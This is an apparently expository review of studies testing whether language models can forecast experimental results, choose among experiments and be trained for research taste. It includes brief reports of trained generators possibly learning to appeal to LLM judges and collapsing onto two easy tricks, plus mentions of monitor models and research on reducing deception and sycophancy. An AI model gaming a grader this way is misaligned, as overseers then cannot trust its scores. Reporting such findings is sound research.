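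*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) is the fairest test for a team choosing between plans, because its forecasts were based on preregistrations instead of finished papers. A language model turned each preregistration into questions about the size of particular effects, and models whose training data ended before the results came out answered them. By October 2026, Vivalt could check the forecasts against 889 effects from 39 papers released that year.

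Half of the best model's forecasts were within 0.054 standard deviations of the measured effect. On an exam with a standard deviation of 15 points, that is less than one point. The average error was larger, at 0.093 standard deviations, because some forecasts missed by much more.

Small errors would not show skill if the effects were also small, because always predicting zero would be nearly right too. Vivalt therefore compared the forecasts with always predicting zero and with always predicting the average effect in the other papers. The models did substantially better than both. A simulation that exactly doubled every effect would only have tied with predicting zero, since both would miss by the full size of each effect.

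The test could include only effects that the researchers reported. If they were more likely to leave out a planned measurement when it showed no effect, the test would contain too few null results.

### A successful forecast that missed the point

A model can score well by predicting results that nobody needed to forecast. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) used a large attempt to replicate an earlier finding about anger at work. The earlier finding was that people see an angry man as more competent and of higher status, but penalize an angry woman.

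In the replication, 7,665 people from 23 countries watched, heard or read about a man or a woman who reacted to a workplace incident with or without anger. They rated this person on six characteristics, including warmth, competence and dominance. Separating the ratings by the person's gender and the participant's gave 24 effects of anger. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 forecast these effects up to 50 times each before the results were published. Each model's average forecasts were then compared with those of 119 researchers and of two groups from a university participant pool, mostly students.

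| Averaged forecast | Correlation with the measured effects | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| Researchers | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| University group 1, unaided | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| University group 2, unaided | 0.84 | 0.17 |

GPT-3.5 failed, while GPT-4 matched the researchers. Both models' training data ended in September 2021, so more recent information does not explain GPT-4's better result. But the untrained groups also put the effects in about the right order, though they made much larger errors in estimating their sizes, so the forecast may have required little more than common sense about how an angry person comes across.

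Lippert and colleagues explain that the high correlations come largely from differences between the six characteristics. The study mainly tested whether anger affects the ratings of men and women differently. The researchers expected people to penalize angry women, but the replication did not reliably find such a bias.

A forecaster can be wrong about a study's main question and still score well. Suppose a study tests whether anger affects ratings of men and women differently, and finds that it lowers a person's rating for warmth by 1 point and raises the rating for dominance by 1 point, regardless of gender. A forecaster predicts changes of −0.7 and +1.3 for men and −1.3 and +0.7 for women. These predictions wrongly include a gender gap of 0.6 points on both characteristics, but their correlation with the true effects is still 0.96.

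Using a model helped individuals a little. In a second experiment, people made their own forecasts and then had 25 minutes to revise them with a GPT-4 chatbot. Their median squared error fell from 0.27 to 0.23. For another group, which could search the web but not use a chatbot, it fell from 0.30 to 0.28. That smaller improvement could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two groups' improvements.

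Lehr and colleagues (2024) report a clearer failure. In their studies, ChatGPT could simulate known results but had little success predicting highly novel data. The version they tested is now old, but the contrast suggests that a good score on familiar effects is weak evidence that a model can predict unfamiliar ones.

### Physics, biology and chemistry

Scores are much lower when the test-taker has to predict specific measurements in the natural sciences. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) has 405 questions about experiments published after March 2025. Half are about biology, and the rest are split between physics and chemistry. Each question describes the setup and the planned measurements. In 40% of the questions the test-taker chooses from three or four options, in 32% it describes the result in its own words, and in 28% it gives a number that has to fall within a range set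 by an expert.

The 15 models scored between 14% and 26%. Human experts, who answered questions in their own specialties, scored about 20%. Random guessing on the multiple-choice questions alone would earn 10% to 13% overall if each had one right answer, so the weakest models did only slightly better than that. Experts answered 9% of the chemistry questions correctly, compared with 23% in biology and 26% in physics.

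The question format made a large difference. The models did best on multiple-choice questions and generally worst on numerical ones. When Sehwag and colleagues removed only the answer options from the multiple-choice questions, almost every model scored lower. This probably explains part of the contrast with BrainBench, where the models always chose between two results, one of which was right.

Experts were much better than models at identifying which results they could predict. Sehwag and colleagues asked both to rate how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on the questions they rated least feasible and about 80% of the time on those they rated most feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time regardless of the rating they gave.

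An expert who is right only 20% of the time overall can therefore still be useful, because a laboratory can act on the expert's confident predictions and run experiments for the rest. If a model has the same score but its confidence doesn't indicate its accuracy, the laboratory can't separate its good forecasts from its bad ones. The models did score higher on the questions that the experts considered feasible. A laboratory could have an expert pick those questions for a model to answer, but the expert would already be good at answering them.

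In BrainBench, by contrast, the models were more often right when the two versions differed more in perplexity. The benchmarks may disagree because they measured confidence differently. SciPredict used ratings that the models stated in words, and Luo and colleagues warn that answers to prompts may be less reliable than the underlying probabilities. But companies often keep those probabilities private, so a research team may have only the stated ratings.

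When experts supplied relevant facts from earlier studies, the models' accuracy rose by only about 3 points on average. Some of this gain came from facts that a model had already learned, so part of the difficulty was identifying which facts mattered. When the models wrote their own background notes, their accuracy usually fell, often because the notes were irrelevant or misleading.

The newest models in the test, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are about a year old, and current ones may do better. But stronger general reasoning may not be enough, since the models' scores on this test correlated only moderately (0.46) with their scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions across many subjects.

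### What makes a result predictable

Models do best when the result follows a pattern that appears often in the literature. Luo concluded from the BrainBench scores that "a great deal of science is not truly novel", according to The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes*. The other studies suggest that the direction of an effect is easier to predict than its size, and that an average effect is easier to predict than a difference between groups. Results are also easier to predict when the alternatives are far apart, as warmth and dominance were in the anger study.

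These conditions do not favor the experiments that a team most needs help with. Suppose a model predicts one of two results with a probability of *p*, and the probability is accurate. The average information from running the experiment, in bits, is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

An experiment with two possible outcomes provides 1 bit of information on average when the forecast is 50%, but only 0.29 bits when it is 95%. A team with a reliable 95% forecast can often skip the experiment. If the team runs it anyway and gets the unlikely result, that result provides 4.3 bits because it contradicts a well-founded expectation.

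A model can have high overall accuracy and still fail to predict any surprising results. If 80 of 100 planned studies will turn out as the field expects, a model that always gives the expected answer scores 80% but misses all 20 surprises. Another model correctly predicts 10 of the surprises but wrongly predicts a surprise in 15 of the other 80 studies. It scores only 75%, but unlike the first model, it can alert researchers to results they do not expect.

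Null results raise a similar problem. They are as scarce in this literature as failed methods are in machine-learning papers, so a model may learn to expect an effect where there is none. Yet correctly forecasting a null result can save a team the most, because it removes the need for the whole study. In the anger replication, the most important finding was that the expected gender bias did not reliably appear, which 119 researchers had not foreseen.

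Luo and colleagues worry that scientists may abandon a study when a model disagrees with their prediction. Sometimes that would be sensible, but in other cases the model would be repeating an error or a gap in the literature that the study would have revealed. A disagreement between a model and an experienced researcher might therefore be a reason to run the experiment, since the result will show that at least one of them is wrong.

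## Do a model's choices of experiment save time and computing?

In most of the tests so far, a model judged somebody else's ideas, and nothing depended on its answer. An AI agent that does its own research has to choose among its own ideas, and each bad choice uses computing time that could have gone to a better experiment. Three studies from August and October 2026 put models in this position. Two found that the models' choices save computing, while the third found little evidence that a model's ranking of its own experiments helps.

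### Writing fifteen changes and running one

*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) builds on AIRA-dojo, an agent that improves machine-learning programs by trial and error. The agent takes the program with the best score so far, has a language model write a change to it, trains the new program and records its score. Writing a change is quick, but training can take hours, so the agent can generate far more changes than it can test.

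The researchers therefore had the agent write 15 changes independently at each step and run only one. A judge model chose that change in a knockout tournament of 14 pairwise comparisons. In each comparison, the judge read both plans, both programs, and a selection of earlier programs with their scores. The same open model, Qwen3.6-27B, wrote and judged the changes, so the improvement did not come from using a stronger model.

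A weak judge can still be useful if it has many candidates. Suppose the candidates' true scores follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of σ, and the judge's estimates have a correlation of *r* with them. On average, the judge's top choice will beat the average candidate by

*r* × σ × *m*,

where *m* is the expected maximum of that many draws from a standard normal curve, about 0.85 for three candidates and 1.74 for 15. A judge with a correlation of only 0.45 gains 0.78σ by choosing from 15. Running three random candidates and keeping the best gains 0.85σ, which is only slightly more, for three times the computing.

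The full test used AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 machine-learning tasks from published papers. The agent had 24 hours on one Nvidia H200 chip and made ten attempts at each task. A score of 0 matches the worst result by any agent, and 1 matches the best published result.

| How the agent picked a change | Average score after 24 hours | Hours to reach 0.684 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 | 24.0 |
| Judge model, reasoning only | 0.711 | 14.9 |
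| Judge model with pilot experiments | 0.729 | 15.5 |
| Running all 15 and keeping the best | 0.748 | – |

The last row is a reference point, not a practical method, and shows what the agent would achieve if it always knew which change would get the best validation score. Foster and colleagues counted only the winning change's running time toward the 24 hours, not the time spent on the other 14. Reasoning alone achieved 42% of the gain in that row, and pilot experiments achieved 70%.

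The gains in score are modest. The scale is logarithmic, so on a hypothetical task where the worst agent gets every answer wrong and the best published method gets 90% right, scores of 0.684, 0.711 and 0.729 would correspond to accuracies of 79.3%, 80.5% and 81.3%. In random pairs of runs on the same task, an agent with either kind of judge beat an agent without one about 59% of the time, and the 95% intervals start just above 50%.

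The time saved is larger, at more than a third of the 24 hours. These figures leave out the time the judge itself took, which was about 40 minutes per run when it used reasoning alone. Subtracting those 40 minutes from the 24 hours lowers the final score only from 0.711 to 0.708.

A pilot experiment is a quick, simplified version of the full one. The second judge could run pilots on the chip for about five minutes before choosing, for example by training the programs on part of the data. This time counted toward the 24 hours, so the agent started more slowly, but it finished ahead. The judge tended to stop its pilots too early, so the researchers told it that it had 45 minutes, which made the pilots more informative.

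They also tested judges on 1,000 pairs of programs from earlier runs. The more promising program in each pair was the one whose line of later versions scored highest. GPT-5 picked it 65% of the time by reasoning alone, 79% with a five-minute pilot and 84% with four hours of experiments. But the earlier agents had spent more time improving programs that scored well immediately, so this definition of promise probably favors a judge that can measure early scores. Pilots did worse when they left out important parts of a program, such as its learning-rate schedule.

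Even without pilots, judges were right 81% of the time when their explanation cited at least five earlier scores, and 65% when it cited none. Some of the cases with cited scores may have been easier, but the pattern fits Wang and colleagues' finding that past results improve a model's predictions.

The full runs covered only one agent, one model and one benchmark, so the size of the saving could be different elsewhere.

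### A researcher that never writes code

In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn had models direct a whole investigation, whereas the judge in AIRA-dojo made one kind of decision and a fixed search procedure made the others. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second model, the Coder, implements it and reports the results, and the Researcher decides what to try next. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so a Researcher can't score higher by writing better code. One monitoring model rejects descriptions so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions, and another rejects reports in which the Coder gives advice.

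Each of the eight tasks has a numerical score and allows 40 hours of computing on one H100. In a sample task that Jaffe and Sherburn published but did not use, the Researcher selects 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. The Coder trains a small model on the selection, and the score is the model's average error across the languages. The web pages contain 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, so one of the Researcher's decisions is how often to repeat the Zulu pages.

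For comparison, 24 human experts took the Researcher's role. Each spent 4 to 16 hours reviewing the relevant literature, then directed the same Coder under the same limits, without AI help in designing experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human standard.

The compute multiplier compares how much computing the expert and the model need to reach the same score:

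*M* = *C*(expert) / *C*(model),

where each *C* is the number of computing hours needed to reach the lower of the two final scores. If the expert finishes at some score after 40 hours and the model reaches it after 20, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model finishes its 40 hours at a score that the expert reached after 10, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. Each model made six attempts per task, and Jaffe and Sherburn combined the results with a geometric mean, so a 4 on one task and a 0.25 on another average to 1. They compared the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Opus 5.0, then converted the results into multiples of the expert's efficiency.

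| | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score (expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
| Best human attempt | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |

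With a multiplier of 2.3, a model needs about 17 hours to reach a result that takes the expert 40. Opus 5.5 is the only model in the standard setup whose interval lies entirely above 1. The intervals are wide because a model's multiplier can vary greatly between tasks. An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, including computing and the other models, while an expert's run cost $9,123, including salary.

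For the leading models at each point in time, the multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Final scores doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration. Both trends can hold because progress usually slows during a run, so a small lead in score can save a lot of computing. If each doubling of computing adds 0.1 to the final score, a model that finishes at 1.14, as Opus 5.5 did, would reach the expert's final score with about 38% of the computing, a multiplier of 2.6. A team that cares mainly about the final result's quality should therefore expect much less improvement than the three-month trend suggests.

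Separating the choice of experiments from the coding does not seem to have held the models back. When Opus 4.8 did both, its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it worked through the Coder. Jaffe and Sherburn also forced Opus 5.0 to keep thinking while its experiments ran. It began to write down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early. It used computing 38% more efficiently, though chance could explain this, and its total costs rose by 53%.

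The best experts were still better at telling a real improvement from luck. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts with the strongest runs began by measuring how much the score varied when they changed nothing, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point.

### Quick scores and given problems

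TasteVal gives every model a fixed problem, so it measures how well a model chooses an approach, but not how well it chooses a problem. *LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste*, a post about TastyBench, calls these skills tactical and strategic taste. Hall and Myers cite the TasteVal trend as a claim that AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months, but their own results in political science suggest that a model can be much better at tactical taste than at strategic taste.

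The tasks also give unusually good feedback. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, and the score the Researcher sees comes from the same kind of data as the final test. In much real research, choosing a measure of progress is part of the problem. Jaffe and Sherburn tried to imitate this by hiding the scoring method and the validation scores in four of the tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts did not work under these conditions, and their results might have fallen as much.

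Another objection is that the models succeeded without original ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5.0 search the literature and classify 540 of the models' final submissions. It found many new combinations of known methods and some modified methods, but no component that was new to the literature. It also found no new components in about 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient runs. The experts' submissions had none either, so this does not show that the models were less original than people on these tasks. Having 40 hours on one chip may favor adapting what already works.

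These gaps matter for forecasts of AI progress. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI might speed up its own development. The estimated chance that better research taste alone would keep progress accelerating rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, which assumes that the unmeasured parts of taste, including the choice of problems, improve as fast as the measured part.

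Some alignment problems can be scored quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy, which public benchmarks can measure. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas did not improve the results. But people still have to decide which measures are worth improving and why, as *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) points out. A remark in the online discussion of Baig and colleagues' TASTE benchmark also suggests that skill gained on problems with checkable answers may not carry over to problems without them.

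### Ranking five experiments before running any

Kanke let models choose the question as well. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments inspired by each. Every model did this once as a single researcher and once as a team of copies that drafted, criticized and merged proposals. A model provider refused one set of requests, leaving 415 experiments. Before any of them ran, each model forecast whether each of its experiments would meet the threshold set for it, and ranked each set of five by how much they were worth pursuing.

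Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol then attempted every experiment, including those ranked last, and 412 of them produced a result. Testing the rankings requires attempting them all, because a team that runs only its favorites can't learn whether the experiments it skipped would have been better. Three auditor models examined the results, rated each experiment's soundness and research value, and ranked the experiments within each set of five.

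Auditors and separate novelty judges considered 194 of the 415 proposals sound, valuable and new. Of these, 73 also went beyond the paper in a way that reviewing models thought few researchers would suggest. The models were less successful at recognizing their best proposals. Their top choices matched the auditors' favorite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for random picks. But this was only 3 percentage points better than the experiment each model had written down first, with a 95% interval from −8 to 15. Top choices were no more likely than random picks to be sound, valuable and new.

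Ranking experiments by the order in which models wrote them works well because models write the obvious ones first, and the auditors tended to rank obvious ones higher. Kanke had the models list obvious follow-ups after reading only the paper. These lists included 61% of the experiments that models wrote first and 35% of those they wrote fifth. Models also stayed close to their original order when choosing, picking the experiment they had written first in 47% of cases.

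They also favored experiments that were likely to succeed. First choices met their thresholds 47% of the time, compared with 29% for last choices. This could make sense if success makes a larger study possible, but a team learns less from an experiment whose result it can already predict.

The models' forecasts were more accurate than one based only on how often other experiments had succeeded. To test whether a model had an advantage in forecasting the results of its own proposals, Kanke asked a fresh copy of the model to make the same forecasts from only the paper and the descriptions of the five proposed experiments. The original's Brier score was better by only 0.006, and the uncertainty interval included zero, so its literature search and reading of the paper's code gave it no measurable advantage. However, each description had to be detailed enough for another model to carry out the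 experiment, so it may already have contained most of what the original had learned.

Models assigned all the quality labels, so an auditor's error could be mistaken for a proposer's. Two of the three auditors were also among the models being tested. The auditors agreed moderately on research value, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.56 and 0.69. In one check, another model planted a flaw in each of ten experiments, and the auditors caught eight without wrongly rejecting any of the originals. This result supports their judgment of soundness but not of value. The 38% is too high if the auditors share the proposers' preference for obvious experiments, and the study could miss good choices if the auditors overlook the value of unusual ones.

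### What each study held fixed

| | Foster and colleagues | Jaffe and Sherburn | Kanke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Task, score and search procedure | Task, score and coding model | Starting paper and implementing models |
| Results available when choosing | Scores of earlier programs, sometimes pilots | All earlier experiments in the run | None from its own experiments |
| Main comparison | Random choice | Best human attempt | Random choice, first experiment written, fresh copy |
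| Measure of success | Test score | Computing needed to reach a score | Ratings by auditor models |

The results conflict less than they seem to. Foster and colleagues found that a model's choice of experiment beats a random one, as did Kanke, but only Kanke also compared it with the order in which the model wrote the experiments. A model that writes five experiments in a row has already done some of the choosing by the time it ranks them, whereas AIRA-dojo wrote its 15 changes independently, so their order carried no information.

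The models in the first two studies could also learn from what had already worked on the same task. A five-minute pilot improved GPT-5's choices more than switching to a better model did. Kanke's models had to rank all five experiments before seeing any results. They were also told that all five would run, so they had little reason to rank them carefully.

Whether a task has a score may matter most, because a score defines what counts as better. Kanke's models instead had to judge what was worth finding out. That is closer to the task in the study by Baig and colleagues, where models chose between safety proposals and did worse than human researchers.

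TasteVal does not show how much of Opus 5.5's advantage comes from choosing among ideas. A Researcher with consistently good ideas could do well even if it picked among them at random. The study by Foster and colleagues isolates the effect of choosing, because the same model writes the candidates whether or not a judge picks between them. For an alignment team, Foster's result applies most directly when the ten proposals are all ways to improve one measurable score. If the proposals address different questions, Kanke's study is more relevant, and it gives the team little reason to trust a model's first choice over the first idea the model wrote down.

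Kanke proposes a study that would combine the strengths of all three. An agent would divide a fixed budget among its own experiments and could change its plans after the first results. Human researchers would get the same budget, to show whether they use it better than the agent.

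## Can research taste be trained?

Most of the judge models so far were not trained for the task. The main exception was the predictor that Wen, Si and colleagues trained on published comparisons, which suggests that training on known outcomes can help. Researchers have since trained models on several kinds of outcome, from citations to the editing history of a project's code. Some train a judge to choose between ideas, while others train a generator to write ideas, often by rewarding it for the ones a judge prefers.

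### Citations and journals

Citations provide the most data. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) formed 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers published through 2024, with 83% of the pairs in physics. The two papers in each pair came from the same specialty and about the same date. Their citation counts differed by at least 8, and by at least 30% of the higher count. The AI judge had to identify the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts.

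An ordinary reward model would learn this task by giving each paper a score *r*. If *w* is the preferred paper and *l* the other one, training reduces the loss

*L* = −log σ(*r*(*w*) − *r*(*l*)),

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) converts the difference in scores into a probability that *w* wins. If *w* scores 2 and *l* scores 1, the model gives *w* a 73% chance and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are the other way round, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes *w*'s score up and *l*'s down.

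The judge that Tong and colleagues trained reasons in writing about the two papers and then names one, without scoring either. During training, it writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer earns 1 point if it names the more cited paper and 0 if it doesn't. An answer's advantage is its points minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has −1.73. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to its original behavior. This method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), needs no examples of good reasoning, because the model learns by trial and error which reasoning leads to the right choice.

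The researchers tested the judge on papers it had not seen, including some from 2025. Besides citations, they tested whether it could predict reviewers' scores at ICLR and Altmetric scores, which measure online attention. The judge saw each pair of papers in both orders, and its choice counted as correct only if it picked the right paper both times.

| Correct in both orders (%) | Qwen3-4B, before | Qwen3-4B, after | Qwen3-30B, before | Qwen3-30B, after |
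|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, main test | 58.1 | 77.3 | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| Citations, 2025 papers | 64.7 | 80.9 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| ICLR review scores | 65.3 | 79.4 | 76.8 | 88.5 |
| Online attention | 70.5 | 82.6 | 78.1 | 86.3 |

On the main test, the trained 30-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than GPT-5.4, which scored 81.6%. A version trained only on computer science papers also improved in other fields, by about a third to a half as much as the version trained on every field. Just a tenth of the pairs came from computer science, so having less training data may explain some of the difference.

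Part of the improvement is in consistency rather than taste. A judge that guesses separately each time it sees a pair, once in each order, scores 25%, but one that always chose the paper with the longer title would score about 50%, even if title length had nothing to do with citations. The smallest model in the study rose from 5.3% to 61.9%, probably in large part because it lost its position bias. Abstracts also usually report results, so the judge was comparing finished papers, not proposals. Some of the 2025 papers had been out for only seven months when the researchers counted their citations.

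Tong and colleagues then used the 4-billion-parameter judge to train a generator. Given the title and abstract of a highly cited paper, the generator wrote a group of follow-up ideas. The judge compared every idea with every other, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. In a group of eight, for example, an idea that won five of its seven comparisons would earn 0.71. Training with GRPO then made the generator more likely to produce ideas like the winners.

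Three language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, compared ideas from the trained 30-billion-parameter generator with ideas from the untrained one. By majority vote, they preferred the trained generator's idea in 81.5% of cases. Most of the gain didn't depend on training the judge on citations, since a generator rewarded by a judge without that training still won 73.0% of the time. No person rated the ideas or tried them out, so the ideas may have improved, or the generator may have learned to write in a way that appeals to language models.

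Journal editors judge a paper earlier than the researchers who cite it do. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained models to predict which of four tiers of journal had published a paper. The models saw a short pitch with the paper's question and theory but no methods or results, so this test is closer to judging a proposal. Guessing would score 25%. The best model in each of eight fields scored between 55.0% in public administration and 85.5% in psychology.

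In management, a trained model with only 4 billion parameters scored 59.2%. Eleven leading models without the training averaged 31.1%, and a majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members, about three per pitch, scored 41.6%. The trained model had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on 4,479 labeled examples. It may also have learned which topics and theories appear in top journals without learning to tell a good study of a topic from a bad one. Still, the trained models were more confident when they were right, so an editor could rely on the confident predictions and check the rest.

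### Benchmark results

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained small models to predict which of two methods would score higher on a given benchmark. They took methods and scores from public leaderboards in natural language processing and had a language model describe each method without its results. This gave them 11,488 pairs. They kept 869 for testing and checked those by hand.

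They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, in two ways. In imitation, the model saw a pair and learned to produce the correct label without reasoning. In reinforcement learning, it wrote out its reasons first and earned a reward if its final choice was right. Before this second kind of training, the researchers had it imitate a small set of explanations, taken from papers, of why one method had beaten another. They then tried DAPO and Dr. GRPO, two variants of GRPO. As in the citation study, a choice had to be right in both orders of the pair.

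| Correct in both orders (%) | NLP | Other fields | Pairs from Wen, Si and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 25.3 | 12.6 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, imitation | 77.1 | 45.7 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasons with DAPO | 71.4 | 48.4 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasons with Dr. GRPO | 71.4 | 49.1 | 67.5 |
| GPT-5, no special training | 61.1 | 46.0 | – |

On NLP, training took the small model from the level of guessing to well above GPT-5, a much larger model from 2025. The results are much less convincing in other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. In those fields, the trained versions did far better than the untrained one, but all scored below the 50% that a fixed rule unrelated to quality would get.

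The skill transferred better to the pairs from Wen, Si and colleagues, where Mule and colleagues' best score was 67.5%. They compare this with 51.4% for GPT-4.1 with a search tool but no training for the task. The trained version picked the winner 77% of the time in the original study, although the two studies may have scored their judges differently.

A judge that gives reasons is easier to check if those reasons are related to its choice. The Dr. GRPO version transferred best, but its reasons grew shorter and shallower during training. It sometimes preferred an idea for being more recent, though the descriptions contained no dates. The DAPO version kept writing coherent reasons but did worse than imitation on two of the three tests. In management, Gong, Li and Zhou also found that imitating labels worked better than reinforcement learning with reasoning. One possible explanation is that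 researchers often work out why a method succeeded only after seeing the results, so the correct reasons may not be available in advance.

### Executed experiments

Leaderboards contain only the ideas that somebody chose to report. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoided this bias by running a model's own ideas, hundreds at a time. For each idea, a language model wrote ten versions of the code changes it needed, and the system ran the first version that fit the existing code. The ideas were for training a small language model faster or improving the further training of a model in math.

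In one approach, the researchers put earlier ideas and their scores in the generator's prompt, without changing its parameters, and asked for variations on the successful ideas as well as new ones. Within ten rounds, accuracy in math rose from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% the best student achieved on the same problem in a Stanford course. The time needed to train the small language model fell from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the human record was 2.1 minutes.

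The other approach was to train the generator itself, a Qwen3-30B model, with each idea's measured score as the reward. The average accuracy of its math ideas rose from 25.3% to 34.3%, counting ideas that failed to run as zero. The best idea in each batch did not improve. On the language-model problem, two simple tricks made up 51 of the 128 ideas in the first batch and 119 of the 128 near the end of training. One replaced a standard component with a common alternative, and the other averaged saved copies of the model. The generator also reasoned less before proposing an idea, probably because ideas that followed long reasoning were more complicated and failed to run more often.

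This kind of training rewards a high average score, but a research team that can test many ideas cares most about the best one. Suppose a safe idea always scores 50%, while a daring one scores 70% one time in 20 and 20% otherwise. Daring ideas average only 22.5%, so training would favor the safe one. But a batch of 128 independent daring ideas would have a 99.9% chance of including at least one that scores 70%. Si and colleagues briefly tried some remedies, including penalizing similar ideas, but saw no clear improvement.

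### Researchers' decisions

A finished paper usually leaves out what the researchers tried and gave up. The history of their code often preserves it, because many teams use Git, a program that records every saved change. *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used the Git histories behind 599 NeurIPS papers to build a dataset called ResearchTrails. A language model sorted the changes into 13,271 research decisions, such as revising a method or adding an experiment. About 76% of the decisions lasted until the end of the recorded history, and the teams replaced or abandoned the rest.

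Models then predicted a project's next decision from its first few. A judge model scored each prediction from 0 to 4, depending on whether it changed the same part of the project in the same way as the actual decision, ignoring exact settings. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite averaged 1.33 without help and 1.62 with advice that Opus 5 had distilled from the histories of 19 other projects. Advice distilled from finished papers left the score at 1.33, and advice from histories with the decisions in random order raised it only to 1.35. The order of the decisions therefore seems to contain useful information that the papers lack.

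In one example from Gong and colleagues, the advice led GPT-5.6 Sol to suggest finding out which component caused the problem before trying a fix. The lie-detection team needs the same habit when its probe gives a puzzling result.

The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on the histories. Imitating the recorded decisions brought its score to 1.20, and reinforcement learning with the similarity score as the reward raised it to 1.51. But the reward depends on how well the model's prediction matches the recorded decision, not on whether that decision was good. A prediction can earn full credit for matching a decision that was later abandoned, and a better experiment that nobody thought of may earn nothing. Trainers could reduce the first problem by rewarding only matches with decisions that lasted.

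### Rubrics and personal ratings

Supervisors often criticize a research plan before anyone carries it out. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) imitated this criticism with rubrics that list what a good plan for a particular goal must include. Experts would take a long time to write thousands of rubrics, so a language model extracted a research goal and ten rubric items from each of several thousand published papers.

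The generator, Qwen3-30B, wrote each plan from the goal alone. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plan using the rubric. Having the rubric makes grading easier than writing the plan. A rubric item counted as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan also met seven general guidelines, including reasonable cost and no overlooked flaws. The reward was the share of items satisfied, minus 1 point if the plan was longer than 750 words or in the wrong format.

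Machine-learning experts then compared plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 goals, with three experts per goal. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and considered 84% of the rubric items necessary for a good plan. The trained model's plans won 73% of the comparisons on soundness but only 36% on feasibility. Nobody carried out the plans, however. The execution study by Si, Hashimoto and Yang showed that an ambitious plan can look much less appealing once someone carries it out.

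Imitation worked well for training judges but failed for training models to write research plans. A smaller model that learned to copy reference plans satisfied only 3.4% of the rubric items, down from 12.0% before training, while reinforcement learning raised its score to as much as 29.7%. Unlike a judge, which copies only a label, a generator copies whole plans, and Goel and colleagues found that it picked up the plans' style while ignoring explicit requirements of the goal.

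Rubrics and citations both assume that researchers share a standard. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models each researcher's taste separately, using only 15 comparisons from each of seven quantum researchers. The system rates every proposal on six criteria, such as novelty and generality, then learns how much weight each researcher gives them. Suppose proposal A is 2 points more novel than proposal B but 1 point less general. A researcher with weights of 0.6 for novelty and 0.4 for generality prefers A, since 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 is positive. One with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 prefers B. Some researchers in the study did have opposite preferences on the same pair, but fixed weights could not explain all of these preferences, so the system also learns rules that apply only to certain proposals.

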